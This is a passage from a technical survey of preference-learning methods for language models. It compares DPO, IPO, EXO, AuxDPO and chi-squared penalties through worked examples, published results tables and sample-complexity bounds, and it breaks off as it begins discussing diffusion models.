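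*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the Bradley–Terry model. A preference of 100 per cent requires an infinite difference in rewards, which outweighs a penalty of any finite strength. This can happen even when the population is divided, because a few labellers can agree by chance. In most language-model datasets nearly every pair has a single label, so the observed preference is nearly always 100 per cent.

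Beta still affects how quickly h grows. If we train the two outputs' scores by plain gradient descent, each extra unit of h late in training takes exp(β) times as many steps as the one before. That factor is about 1.1 when beta is 0.1 and about 22,000 when beta is 10. A large beta can therefore look like a firm limit in a short run, although it only slows the policy down.

RLHF is partly protected here because its reward network never outputs an infinite reward. If the fitted reward difference between A and B stops at 5, a beta of 1 gives odds of 148 to one, and a larger beta gives lower odds. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is important in keeping RLHF policies near the reference model, and that DPO loses it by skipping the reward network.

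### IPO

Their remedy begins with a more general objective. Let y′ be an output from some comparison policy, such as the one that wrote the data. The goal is to maximise the average of

Ψ(chance that people prefer y to y′)

over the policy's outputs, minus β × KL(π || π_ref). Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the objective behind RLHF and DPO. This function is very steep near 1. Raising a preference from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to it, while raising one from 50 to 60 per cent adds only 0.4. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so the reward is simply a win rate and cannot exceed 1.

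The optimal policy still has the familiar form, with the win rate as the reward. It requires that, for any two outputs,

h = (difference in their win rates) / β.

To avoid estimating the win rates, Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels can replace them in a squared loss. Each pair enters the loss twice. Read as a win for the preferred output, it has a target of 1/β for h. Read in reverse, as a loss for the rejected output, it has a target of zero. The sum of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between, which gives the IPO loss:

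(h − 1/(2β))².

With a beta of 0.1, training widens the margin until it is 5 above the reference model's. If it goes further, the loss rises and training narrows the margin again.

The table shows how often the optimal policy produces A when the reference model is neutral and data and training are unlimited.

| Labellers who prefer A | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 10 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
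| 60% | 51% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 55% | 51% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 61% | 51% | 99% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% | 62% |

With a beta of 10, the DPO policy's probability of giving the preferred response jumps from 61 to 100 per cent when the number of labellers who prefer it rises from 99 to all 100, while the IPO policy hardly changes. However, the same beta is a stronger penalty in IPO because win rates span a much smaller range than Bradley–Terry rewards, so a developer who switches from DPO to IPO would normally need a smaller beta.

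Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on a policy with three outputs, training for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. In one dataset, A beat B and C, and B beat C. The policy trained with DPO ended up always producing A at every beta they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when beta was large. These are toy problems, and they left tests on language models to future work.

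*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO, like DPO, can leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one, because IPO adds the same amount to every reference margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a more basic objection to both methods, which is that the loss controls the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model.

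### Where the missing probability goes

When both answers in a pair become less likely, the policy must produce something else more often. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can make the reverse KL infinite, even when the implicit reward is almost perfect on every output in the data.

The example has three outputs, A, B and C, and the reference model produces only A and B. If training makes the implicit rewards of A and B both too low by 0.01, and beta is 0.1, each has exp(−0.01/0.1), or 90.5 per cent, of its optimal probability. The other 9.5 per cent goes to C, which the reference model never produces, so the reverse KL is infinite. The same error gives C more probability when beta is smaller, reaching 63 per cent at a beta of 0.01.

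In a real network, C would have a small reference probability instead of zero. If that probability were one in a trillion, a trained model that gave C a probability of 9.5 per cent would add a finite amount, about 2.4, to the reverse KL, but the DPO loss does not include this increase. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. In both cases the data constrain the differences between implicit rewards, so an equal error in all the rewards cancels out.

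RLHF avoids the problem because it samples answers from the policy during training. If the policy starts to write C, the samples include C and the penalty applies to it. The earlier limit on the optimum's reverse KL, the gain in reward divided by beta, therefore holds whenever the learned reward is bounded. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail if its reward network could give C an unlimited score. Developers routinely clip or normalise those scores, but a reward that consists of a log density ratio has no equally natural cap.

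A drop in the probability of both answers isn't always harmful. Suppose the network represents three outputs as points on a line, with B halfway between A and C, and can only shift probability along it. If the starting policy is uniform and labellers prefer B to A, training moves probability towards C. The policy might become (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). Both A and B are now less likely than before, which is good if C is the best of the three. Song and colleagues use an example of this kind to explain how DPO can find answers better than any in its data. Without such a link between outputs, nothing in the loss directs the probability taken from the two answers towards good ones.

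### Restoring the penalty with fresh samples

Song and colleagues' hybrid method keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds an explicit penalty,

λ × KL(π || π_ref),

which it estimates from the policy's own answers. At each step the policy generates some answers, and training lowers the log-probability of each in proportion to its log density ratio. The new answers need no labels and no reward network, so the extra cost is mainly the time to generate them.

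They compared the method with DPO on Reddit summaries, training two sizes of Pythia for one pass through the data. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the table shows averages and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
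| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

The hybrid policies performed better than DPO's and stayed closer to the reference model, although PPO still had a higher win rate. The hybrid method's reverse KL also stayed lower than DPO's in a longer run of five passes. When only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0 per cent to 30.7 per cent with the hybrid method and 28.4 per cent with DPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it at 8.09.

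The hybrid method has two penalties where DPO has one, and the results include only one DPO policy for each model. A larger beta would also have reduced DPO's reverse KL and might have produced some of the same gain in quality. But the loss would still not have responded to outputs missing from the data, so the theoretical argument for fresh samples doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

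The first careful measurements of over-optimisation came from RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers, and trained policies against a second reward model that had learned from the first model's labels. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether over-optimisation would occur there too.

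Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the penalty does restrain the trained model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with max(0, 1 − βh). They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

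Under all three losses, quality rose with the distance from the reference model and then fell. Training more weakly penalised 6.9B models for longer mostly made them worse. They did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then lost quality as their reverse KL kept growing. The 1B model drifted furthest and started to decline almost at once. A formula from the earlier RLHF work fitted the results well:

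win rate = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π || π_ref),

and a and b are fitted constants. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence supports a hump more than any particular curve.

IPO drifted less than the other two, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. The IPO loss in these experiments was (βh − 1)², which is lowest at h = 1/β, twice the target in Azar and colleagues' version, so these results were not simply due to a nearer target. IPO stops pushing h up at that point, whereas DPO continues with a weight of 0.27, about half of what it had at the start.

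Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. The probability of the preferred answers was also hard to interpret, because the win rate first improved as that probability fell, then got worse. If the reference model has learned to imitate those answers, their average log density ratio is approximately minus the forward KL, so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, suggest monitoring the policy's most probable next tokens instead. They found that quality was declining when the entropy over those tokens or their combined probability fell.

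Length explains part of the decline, since DPO exaggerates any preference for long answers in the data. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL, but quality still rose and then fell as KL increased. The smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

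They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards, and the 6.9B model was less affected than the 1B one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

### Reweighting the old data

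Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to get the benefit of fresh samples without generating any. They begin by expanding the DPO loss around h = 0, where training starts:

−log σ(βh) ≈ log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The second term of the expansion pushes the margin up and the third pulls it back, so the third acts as the penalty. If the policy itself generates the answers, the gradient of the average of h² is proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL. The IPO loss is quadratic, so its expansion is exact.

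Offline, the reference model wrote the answers, so the average of h² over two independent answers is twice the variance of the log density ratio among the reference model's outputs. This variance is zero whenever the probabilities of all those outputs have changed by the same factor. A policy therefore incurs no penalty if it halves the probability of every answer the reference model would give and moves the other half to nonsense. Song and colleagues found the same weakness. In a problem with four outputs, Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient of this term with that of the true reverse KL. The two gradients nearly agreed when beta was large, but could point in opposite directions when it was small.

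Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues therefore multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

w = u_w × u_l,

where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the two answers. Because these products can be enormous, they cap w. A cap of about 2.7 worked best in their tests.

The weights can also become tiny. If every token in two 100-token answers becomes 5 per cent less likely, w falls to about 0.00004, and the pair has almost no further effect. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the average density ratio does fall during training, so fewer pairs contribute, and they compare the result to early stopping. That comparison describes the method better than calling it a restored penalty, because the weight shrinks the pull back towards the reference model as much as the push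 away from it. A policy that has drifted therefore stops moving but does not return. The method also has no samples of outputs that are missing from the data.

Stopping training at the right time still helps. In a summarisation test with Llama-3.2-3B, where a fixed reward model supplied the labels, most methods with a beta of 0.01 peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined. The weighted version of DPO levelled off at a reverse KL of about 30 and did not decline. χPO also avoided the worst of the over-optimisation. With a beta of 0.1, the weighted method moved further from the reference model than the others and had a higher win rate, so its advantage does not come only from staying closer to that model.

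The next table gives results for chat, with a beta of 0.05 and one pass through the data. The first column is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the method's answer better than the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO + supervised loss | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
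| Weighted DPO | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The gain on helpful and harmless dialogue is clear, but the differences on the other two benchmarks are small and have no error estimates.

### The KL in the penalty and the KL in the fit

Besides the data, the network itself can cause trouble, because it may be unable to represent the regularised optimum π*. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, cite a proof that models that generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref × exp(r/β). In such cases the policy can only approximate π*, and the loss determines which approximation it learns.

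The penalty, KL(π || π_ref), defines the target π*, but a second KL divergence measures how well the policy π fits π*. RLHF minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π || π*). Ji and colleagues prove that DPO minimises the forward divergence, KL(π* || π). Their proof covers a generalised DPO loss that compares many answers to each prompt and replaces the labels with probabilities from a reward model. Ordinary DPO is the version with two answers and a definite winner.

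Here the textbook labels for the two directions do apply, because the target is fixed and the divergence is the whole objective. Suppose the target for three outputs is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), and the network can only represent policies of the form

((1 − q)², 2q(1 − q), q²).

The forward fit has to cover both good outputs, so its closest fit is q = 0.5, which gives (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and produces the bad output half the time. The reverse fit concentrates on one of the good outputs. It is either (0.95, 0.05, 0.0006), at q = 0.025, or the mirror image, which favours the third output. It has less variety but rarely produces the bad output.

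Ji and colleagues' method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), minimises a reverse KL divergence while still training on a fixed set of answers. It takes several answers from the reference model and builds two distributions over them. The first gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The second uses the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, normalised over the set. EXO minimises the KL divergence between the two, with the policy's distribution as the first argument. As the number of answers grows, its gradient approaches that of the original penalised objective, even if the network cannot represent π*.

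With preference pairs there are only two shares. The policy's share for the preferred answer is s = σ(βh). A label of 1 and 0 would make the reverse KL infinite, so EXO softens it to 1 − ε and ε, which gives the loss

s log[s/(1 − ε)] + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/ε].

The loss is lowest at s = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 and beta = 0.1, this gives h = 46, so EXO has a finite target for each pair, as IPO does.

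The direction of the fit matters most for pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. If the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher by 5, DPO weights the update by 0.99, while EXO with the same ε weights it by only 0.06. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that fit worst, whereas EXO largely ignores them and trains mainly on the rest.

Ji and colleagues first tested this on the film-review task from the original DPO experiments. At any given reverse KL, EXO achieved a higher reward than DPO. The generalised DPO loss improved with four answers per prompt but got worse with eight, which they attribute to the forward fit. For one prompt, they also estimated the trained policies' probabilities over 256 sampled answers. DPO gave too much weight to answers that were unlikely under the reference model, whereas EXO was close to the optimum for the common ones.

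The following results are for summarisation with Pythia-2.8B. They show the percentage of comparisons that each method won, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Learns from | Against the starting model | Against the preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO | Pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| DPO, generalised | Reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 |
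| EXO | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 |

The direction of the fit may not explain all of EXO's large lead. On pairs, EXO also softened the labels and DPO did not, and softening alone would have given DPO a finite target. Both methods used the same settings in the main results, including beta. The results with a reward model are a better test because both losses used soft labels from the same source. EXO still beat DPO by 18.5 points when each was compared with the starting model.

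### DPO as a misspecified estimator

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network is too limited, DPO can produce a policy worse than the one it started from. This can happen even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and an optimiser that always finds the minimum of the loss.

A network with few parameters can express only some implicit rewards, and the true reward is usually not among them. Statisticians call such an estimator misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO picks the expressible reward r that minimises

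sum over pairs of n × KL(true preference || preference predicted by r),

where n is the number of times labellers compared that pair. The truth comes first, so this is a forward KL, as in Ji and colleagues' analysis, although Gopalan and colleagues call it reverse. If some expressible reward predicts every preference correctly, the values of n do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and the pairs that occur most often decide the outcome.

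Their smallest example has three outputs, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(exp(θ), exp(−θ), 1).

At θ = 0 all three outputs are equally likely, and this is also the reference model. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and there is no way to raise both relative to C. The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by βθ, and the implicit reward of B exceeds that of C by −βθ. Each comparison therefore asks for a different value of θ:

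| Comparison | True difference in reward | βθ that would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | −2 |
| B against A | 1 | −0.5 |

The best output is B, so θ should be negative. But if nearly all the labels compare A with C, DPO sets βθ close to 1. With β = 1, the policy becomes (0.67, 0.09, 0.24). It now gives A a higher probability than B, although labellers prefer B, and its expected reward has fallen from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with the correct reward and the same β would set θ to about −1, which gives (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) and an expected reward of 2.42.

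A moderate imbalance is enough to make DPO move the wrong way. With equal numbers of each comparison, βθ is about −0.43, which is the right direction. The direction reverses once labels for A against C are about 3.6 times as common as labels for each of the other pairs. In a real dataset, that ratio depends on which answers people happened to sample and compare.

The reference model produces each output a third of the time, so poor coverage does not explain the failure here. Song and colleagues prove that DPO succeeds when the reference model covers every possible policy, but they also assume that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's outputs, and no value of θ makes it accurate in this example. If its reward is correct, RLHF cannot fall below its starting point in the same way, because it could always leave the policy unchanged. However, its reward network could be misspecified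 too.

### Extra variables as a remedy

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer, so that the policy no longer has to explain the labels by itself. With complete freedom, the δ values could explain every label and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would not change the direction in which RLHF moves the policy from the reference model. The condition is that

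the average of δ(y) × ∇log π_ref(y) over the reference model's outputs is zero,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition means that A and B must have the same δ. This shared adjustment can raise both relative to C, which the policy could not do. It does not affect the comparison of A with B, which fixes βθ at −0.5. Setting δ for A and B 1.5 above δ for C fits all three comparisons exactly, so it no longer matters how often each one occurs. With β = 1, the policy is (0.19, 0.51, 0.31), which makes B the most likely output. Its expected reward is 2.20, less than RLHF's 2.42, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

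The theory behind AuxDPO fits language models less well, because the method then needs one δ for each answer in the data. A model with billions of parameters has far more parameters than the dataset has answers, so the gradients of different answers are probably independent. If they are, the δ values meet the condition exactly only when they are all zero, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues enforce the condition loosely, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the δ values away from zero. Improvements in large models may therefore have another cause, such as the extra variables absorbing noise in the labels.

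The improvements are substantial. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro after training on either UltraFeedback or part of MMLU-Pro, with right and wrong answers as the pairs.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback (%) | Trained on MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

Gopalan and colleagues also varied how many parameters training could change, from the whole network down to its last block or a small adapter within it. If limited capacity is the problem, AuxDPO should help most in the smallest settings. They report a clear advantage there, with 20 random seeds per setting. But AuxDPO also led by 12 points on MMLU-Pro after training the whole of Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, where limited capacity should matter least.

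## How much data does each penalty need?

Under Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO, halving the error takes four times as much data, while under other theorems it takes only twice as much. These results don't conflict, because error is defined differently in each case. Huang and colleagues define it in terms of the trained policy's expected true reward. The other theorems subtract the penalty from that reward, which gives the objective that the regularised optimum maximises.

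Let ε be the largest shortfall from the best possible score that we will accept. If the score is true reward, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 1/ε². If the score is penalised reward, it can grow as 1/ε. For an ε of 0.01, these terms are 10,000 and 100, before multiplying by other factors such as coverage.

### Why the penalised score is easier

Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, A's true reward is 0.1 higher than B's, and beta is 0.1. The reverse KL optimum produces A with probability σ(1), or about 0.731. A learner that underestimates the reward difference produces A less often.

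| Learned difference | Probability of A | True reward lost | Penalty saved | Penalised score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| 0.08 | 0.690 | 0.0041 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |

Near the optimum, a small step changes the reward and the penalty by almost the same amount. The penalised score is therefore flat there, so the loss comes only from the curvature and grows with the square of the step. Doubling the error doubles the lost reward but quadruples the lost score. Errors in a learned reward typically shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so the lost score shrinks as 1/n.

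True reward does not level off near its maximum, because the best policy always gives the best output. A learner needs about 1/ε² samples to tell apart two outputs whose rewards differ by ε, and with fewer it may pick the worse one and lose ε in reward.

This is a worst case, in which the two best outputs are nearly tied. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, looks only at the response that the learned reward ranks highest. If the best response always leads the others by a fixed margin, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the number needed grows only as log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes twice as much data instead of 10,000 times as much. But a language model can nearly always reword its best answer without making it much worse, so a fixed margin is plausible only for a short list of distinct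 candidates.

### When the penalty is weak

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved the 1/ε rate for reverse KL with either observed rewards or preference pairs. Earlier proofs compared the learned policy with the optimum in a way that made the two penalties cancel, leaving only the average error in the reward, which shrinks as 1/√n.

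They also proved a lower limit for observed rewards. Apart from constants and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions, every method needs at least

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

samples in the worst case. With an ε of 0.01, this is 1,000 for a beta of 0.1, and 10,000 for a beta of 0.01 or less. The fast rate therefore helps only when ε is smaller than beta.

The fast rate also loses its advantage when the goal is high true reward, because β must then shrink in proportion to ε. If a policy's penalised score is within ε of the best, its true reward can fall short of another policy's by at most ε plus β times the other policy's reverse KL. Suppose the best output has a reference probability of 0.001. A policy that always gives this output has a reverse KL of log 1,000, or 6.9, so β must be about ε/6.9 to keep the penalty down to ε. The number of samples is then 1/(βε) = 6.9/ε², or 69,000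 for an ε of 0.01.

### What the data must cover

Most of these theorems concern contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a prompt, one output and a noisy reward for it. The reference model usually generates the outputs, so the learned reward is accurate on average over that model's outputs. Whether this is enough depends on the divergence.

For an f-divergence, the optimum satisfies r = β f′(u) + λ, where u is the density ratio. A small error e in an output's reward therefore changes its density ratio by about e/(β f″(u)), where f″ is the second derivative of f. The penalised score lost is at most about half the average, over the reference model's outputs, of

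e² / (β f″(u)).

An error matters more when f″ is smaller. The table shows the weight, 1/f″(u), given to an error on an output that the policy has made 100 times as likely.

| Divergence | f″(u) | Weight when u = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared + KL (χPO) | 1 + 1/u | 0.99 |
| Reverse KL | 1/u | 100 |
| Forward KL | 1/u² | 10,000 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2u(u + 1)) | 20,200 |

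Under reverse KL, weighting by u turns an average over the reference model's outputs into an average over the policy's outputs. This approximation holds for small errors. For larger errors, the loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error under some policy between the optimum and the learned policy. Since nobody knows in advance which outputs that policy is most likely to produce, the 2024 proof required the data to cover every policy.

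In their work on f-divergences, Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement by using pessimism. Their method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each learned reward, so that with high probability every error is an underestimate. Moving from the optimum towards the learned policy lowers the probability of the outputs whose rewards are most underestimated. The average squared error is therefore highest at the optimum, and data that cover the optimal policy are enough for the fast rate.

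They also proved that this coverage is necessary. Let C be the optimal policy's largest density ratio, a stricter measure than the average used for χPO. The lower limit on the number of samples is then C times the earlier one. To see why, suppose a rare output has a reference probability of 1/C, and its reward exceeds the common output's by β log(C − 1). The optimal policy produces both equally often, but only about n/C of the n samples show the rare one. The error in its estimated reward is therefore about √(C/n), which lowers the penalised score by about C/(βn). With C = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the requirement rises from 1,000 samples to 10,000.

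The result is different if f is strongly convex, meaning that f″ never falls below some positive constant. Chi-squared and χPO's mixture meet this condition, but neither direction of KL does. Zhao and colleagues proved that when f is strongly convex, the number of samples needed grows as 1/(βε), without any coverage condition or need for pessimism. They also proved a matching lower bound.

Their simulations agreed with the theory. In problems with two outputs, the loss shrank roughly as 1/n under both penalties. Worse coverage increased the loss under reverse KL but hardly affected it under chi-squared. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a less even reference policy raised the loss under reverse KL until the sample was large, whereas under chi-squared the difference disappeared at a smaller sample size. Each penalty had its own penalised score, so these tests do not show which penalty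 leads to better outputs.

### Chi-squared and true reward

Coverage is central to Huang and colleagues' case for chi-squared because they judged policies by true reward. Chi-squared needs no coverage here because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a strongly convex penalty keeps both the optimum and the learned policy close to the reference model. This makes the learner's task easier, since the optimum it has to approach is nearby.

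Suppose a good output has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.001, and the only other output has a reward of 0. The table uses a beta of 0.1.

| Penalty | Optimal probability of the good output | Penalised score lost by returning the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.957 | 0.313 |
| Chi-squared | 0.011 | 0.005 |

With an ε of 0.01, a learner using the chi-squared penalty can succeed without any data by returning the reference model, even though that model misses 99.9 per cent of the available reward. Lowering beta to 0.001 would make the chi-squared optimum always give the good output. But it would also raise 1/(βε) from 1,000 to 100,000, so poor coverage would again increase the amount of data needed, this time because beta is smaller.

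### Forward KL

In their analysis of several reference models, Aminian and colleagues gave the first bound on how much data forward KL needs. The bound grew as 1/ε² and required the data to cover every policy within a certain forward KL of the reference model. The proof for strongly convex penalties could not improve on this, because the curvature of forward KL can be as small as the reference model's smallest probability, which is close to zero for a language model.

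In their 2026 paper on forward KL, Zhao and colleagues proved the first 1/ε bounds, again by using pessimistic rewards and covering only the optimal policy. For a finite problem with S prompts and A possible outputs, the number of samples is at most about

S × A × C² / (βε),

ignoring logarithms. A second bound, for general classes of reward function, multiplies C by another measure of coverage. The argument used for reverse KL does not work here, because the average error need not be highest at the optimum. They instead bounded the loss directly by an average of u² × e², which is where the square comes from.

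In the example with one good output, the forward KL optimum has a density ratio of 900, so C² is 810,000. The corresponding factor for reverse KL is 957. If the square is unavoidable, forward KL needs far more data than reverse KL when the best output is rare, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable. The lower limit is S × A/(βε), but its proof uses a reference model that produces all outputs equally often, so we can infer little from it about how much extra data poor coverage requires.

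The slow rate returns when the penalty is weak, as it does for reverse KL. In problems with two outputs, the worst-case loss is at least about

min(1/(βn), 1/√n).

With 10,000 samples, the error bound is 0.001 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.01 for a beta of 0.01 or less, ignoring constants. It stops growing at small beta because the pessimistic method also has a 1/ε² guarantee that does not depend on beta. Exactly where the rate changes in larger problems is still unknown.

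### The nearly exact rate for reverse KL

For reverse KL in finite problems, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the rate up to logarithmic factors. The worst-case loss of the best method is about

SAC/(βn) when n is above SAC/β², and √(SAC/n) when it is below.

A simple version of the pessimistic method achieves this. For example, with one prompt, ten outputs and a C of 5, SAC is 50. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

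| Beta | Samples at which the fast rate begins | Samples for a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 million | 500,000 |

For finite problems, the previous bound was larger by a factor of SA, which is ten in this example. The previous lower bound did not grow with the number of outputs.

Under a strong penalty, the number of outputs matters because the optimal policy keeps some probability on all of them, so the learner has to estimate every reward. Under a weak penalty, the hardest problems have many equally good outputs. Suppose the reference model is uniform and two thirds of the outputs are slightly worse than the rest. The optimal policy spreads its probability over the best third, so C is only about 3 however many outputs there are, but the learner still has to work out which outputs those are.

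These formulas are no use for a language model, which has too many possible outputs. Bounds for general classes of reward function avoid this problem by assuming that what the learner finds out about one answer also applies to others. The upper and lower bounds for these classes still do not quite match.

### From observed rewards to preference pairs

Zhao and colleagues extended both of their main results on f-divergences to preference pairs labelled under the Bradley–Terry model, where reverse KL still needs coverage of the optimal policy and chi-squared still needs no coverage condition. The 1/ε bounds for forward KL and the nearly exact rate for reverse KL apply only to observed rewards, so Aminian and colleagues' 1/ε² bound is still the one that applies to forward KL with preference pairs.

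The pessimistic methods are also unlike DPO, which does not account for uncertainty. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied a simpler approach in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), fitting a reward to the pairs and using it without adjustment. They too obtained a 1/ε rate, and extended it to preferences that no reward can explain. For rewards between 0 and 1, reverse KL limits density ratios to exp(1/β), so the reference model covers every candidate policy to some extent.

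The number of pairs needed increases by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for a beta of 0.1 and about 10^43 for a beta of 0.01. This factor may greatly overstate the data needed for typical problems, because in simulations the simple approach did about as well as methods that adjust for uncertainty. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, found the same exponential dependence in finite problems with several steps and observed rewards. Without pessimism, their bound grows exponentially with both the number of steps and the KL parameter. Adding pessimism removes this explicit exponential factor.

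Kang notes that DPO gives the same policy as this simple approach if it searches the same set of policies and optimises the loss exactly. Ordinary DPO, with its uncapped implicit reward and limited network, does not meet these conditions. The 1/ε rate therefore applies to an idealised DPO, and it would be hard to justify using these bounds to choose a penalty for a real training run.

The theory more clearly supports collecting new comparisons during training. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that the coverage factor no longer multiplies the 1/(βε) term when a second round of data is partly generated by a policy trained on the first. With a coverage factor of 100, a β of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the number of samples needed falls from about 100,000 to about 10,000.

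Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed the DPO loss itself for policies whose log density ratios are linear in a fixed set of features. They proved that any method that learns only from n comparisons of the reference model's outputs, including DPO, has a worst-case KL(π* || π) of at least about C/n once n is large enough. C measures coverage of the features, and in their hardest cases it grows exponentially with the distance between the reference model and the target.

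Repeated DPO can improve its coverage. The first batch of comparisons moves the policy towards the target, so the next batch, drawn from the new policy, is more informative. For an error of ε in the policy's parameters, the stated requirement is about C × log(1/ε) comparisons, against C/ε² for a fixed dataset. With an ε of 0.01, these are 4.6C and 10,000C. This advantage cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because labels are noisy and even n comparisons drawn from the optimal policy leave a parameter error of about 1/√n. The logarithmic term is best understood as the number of comparisons needed to escape poor coverage, after which the policy still needs enough labels to average out the noise.

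## Evidence from image, video and robot models

People can also compare images, video clips and robot movements, and developers use versions of DPO to train models that generate them. Most of these models are diffusion models or close relatives. Computing the probability of their outputs takes a lot of computation, so developers approximate it, which changes how the regularisation penalty works.

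### How a diffusion model generates

In training, a diffusion model sees clean images mixed with random noise. If x₀ is the clean image and ε is the noise, the noisy image at step t is

x_t = a_t x₀ + s_t ε,

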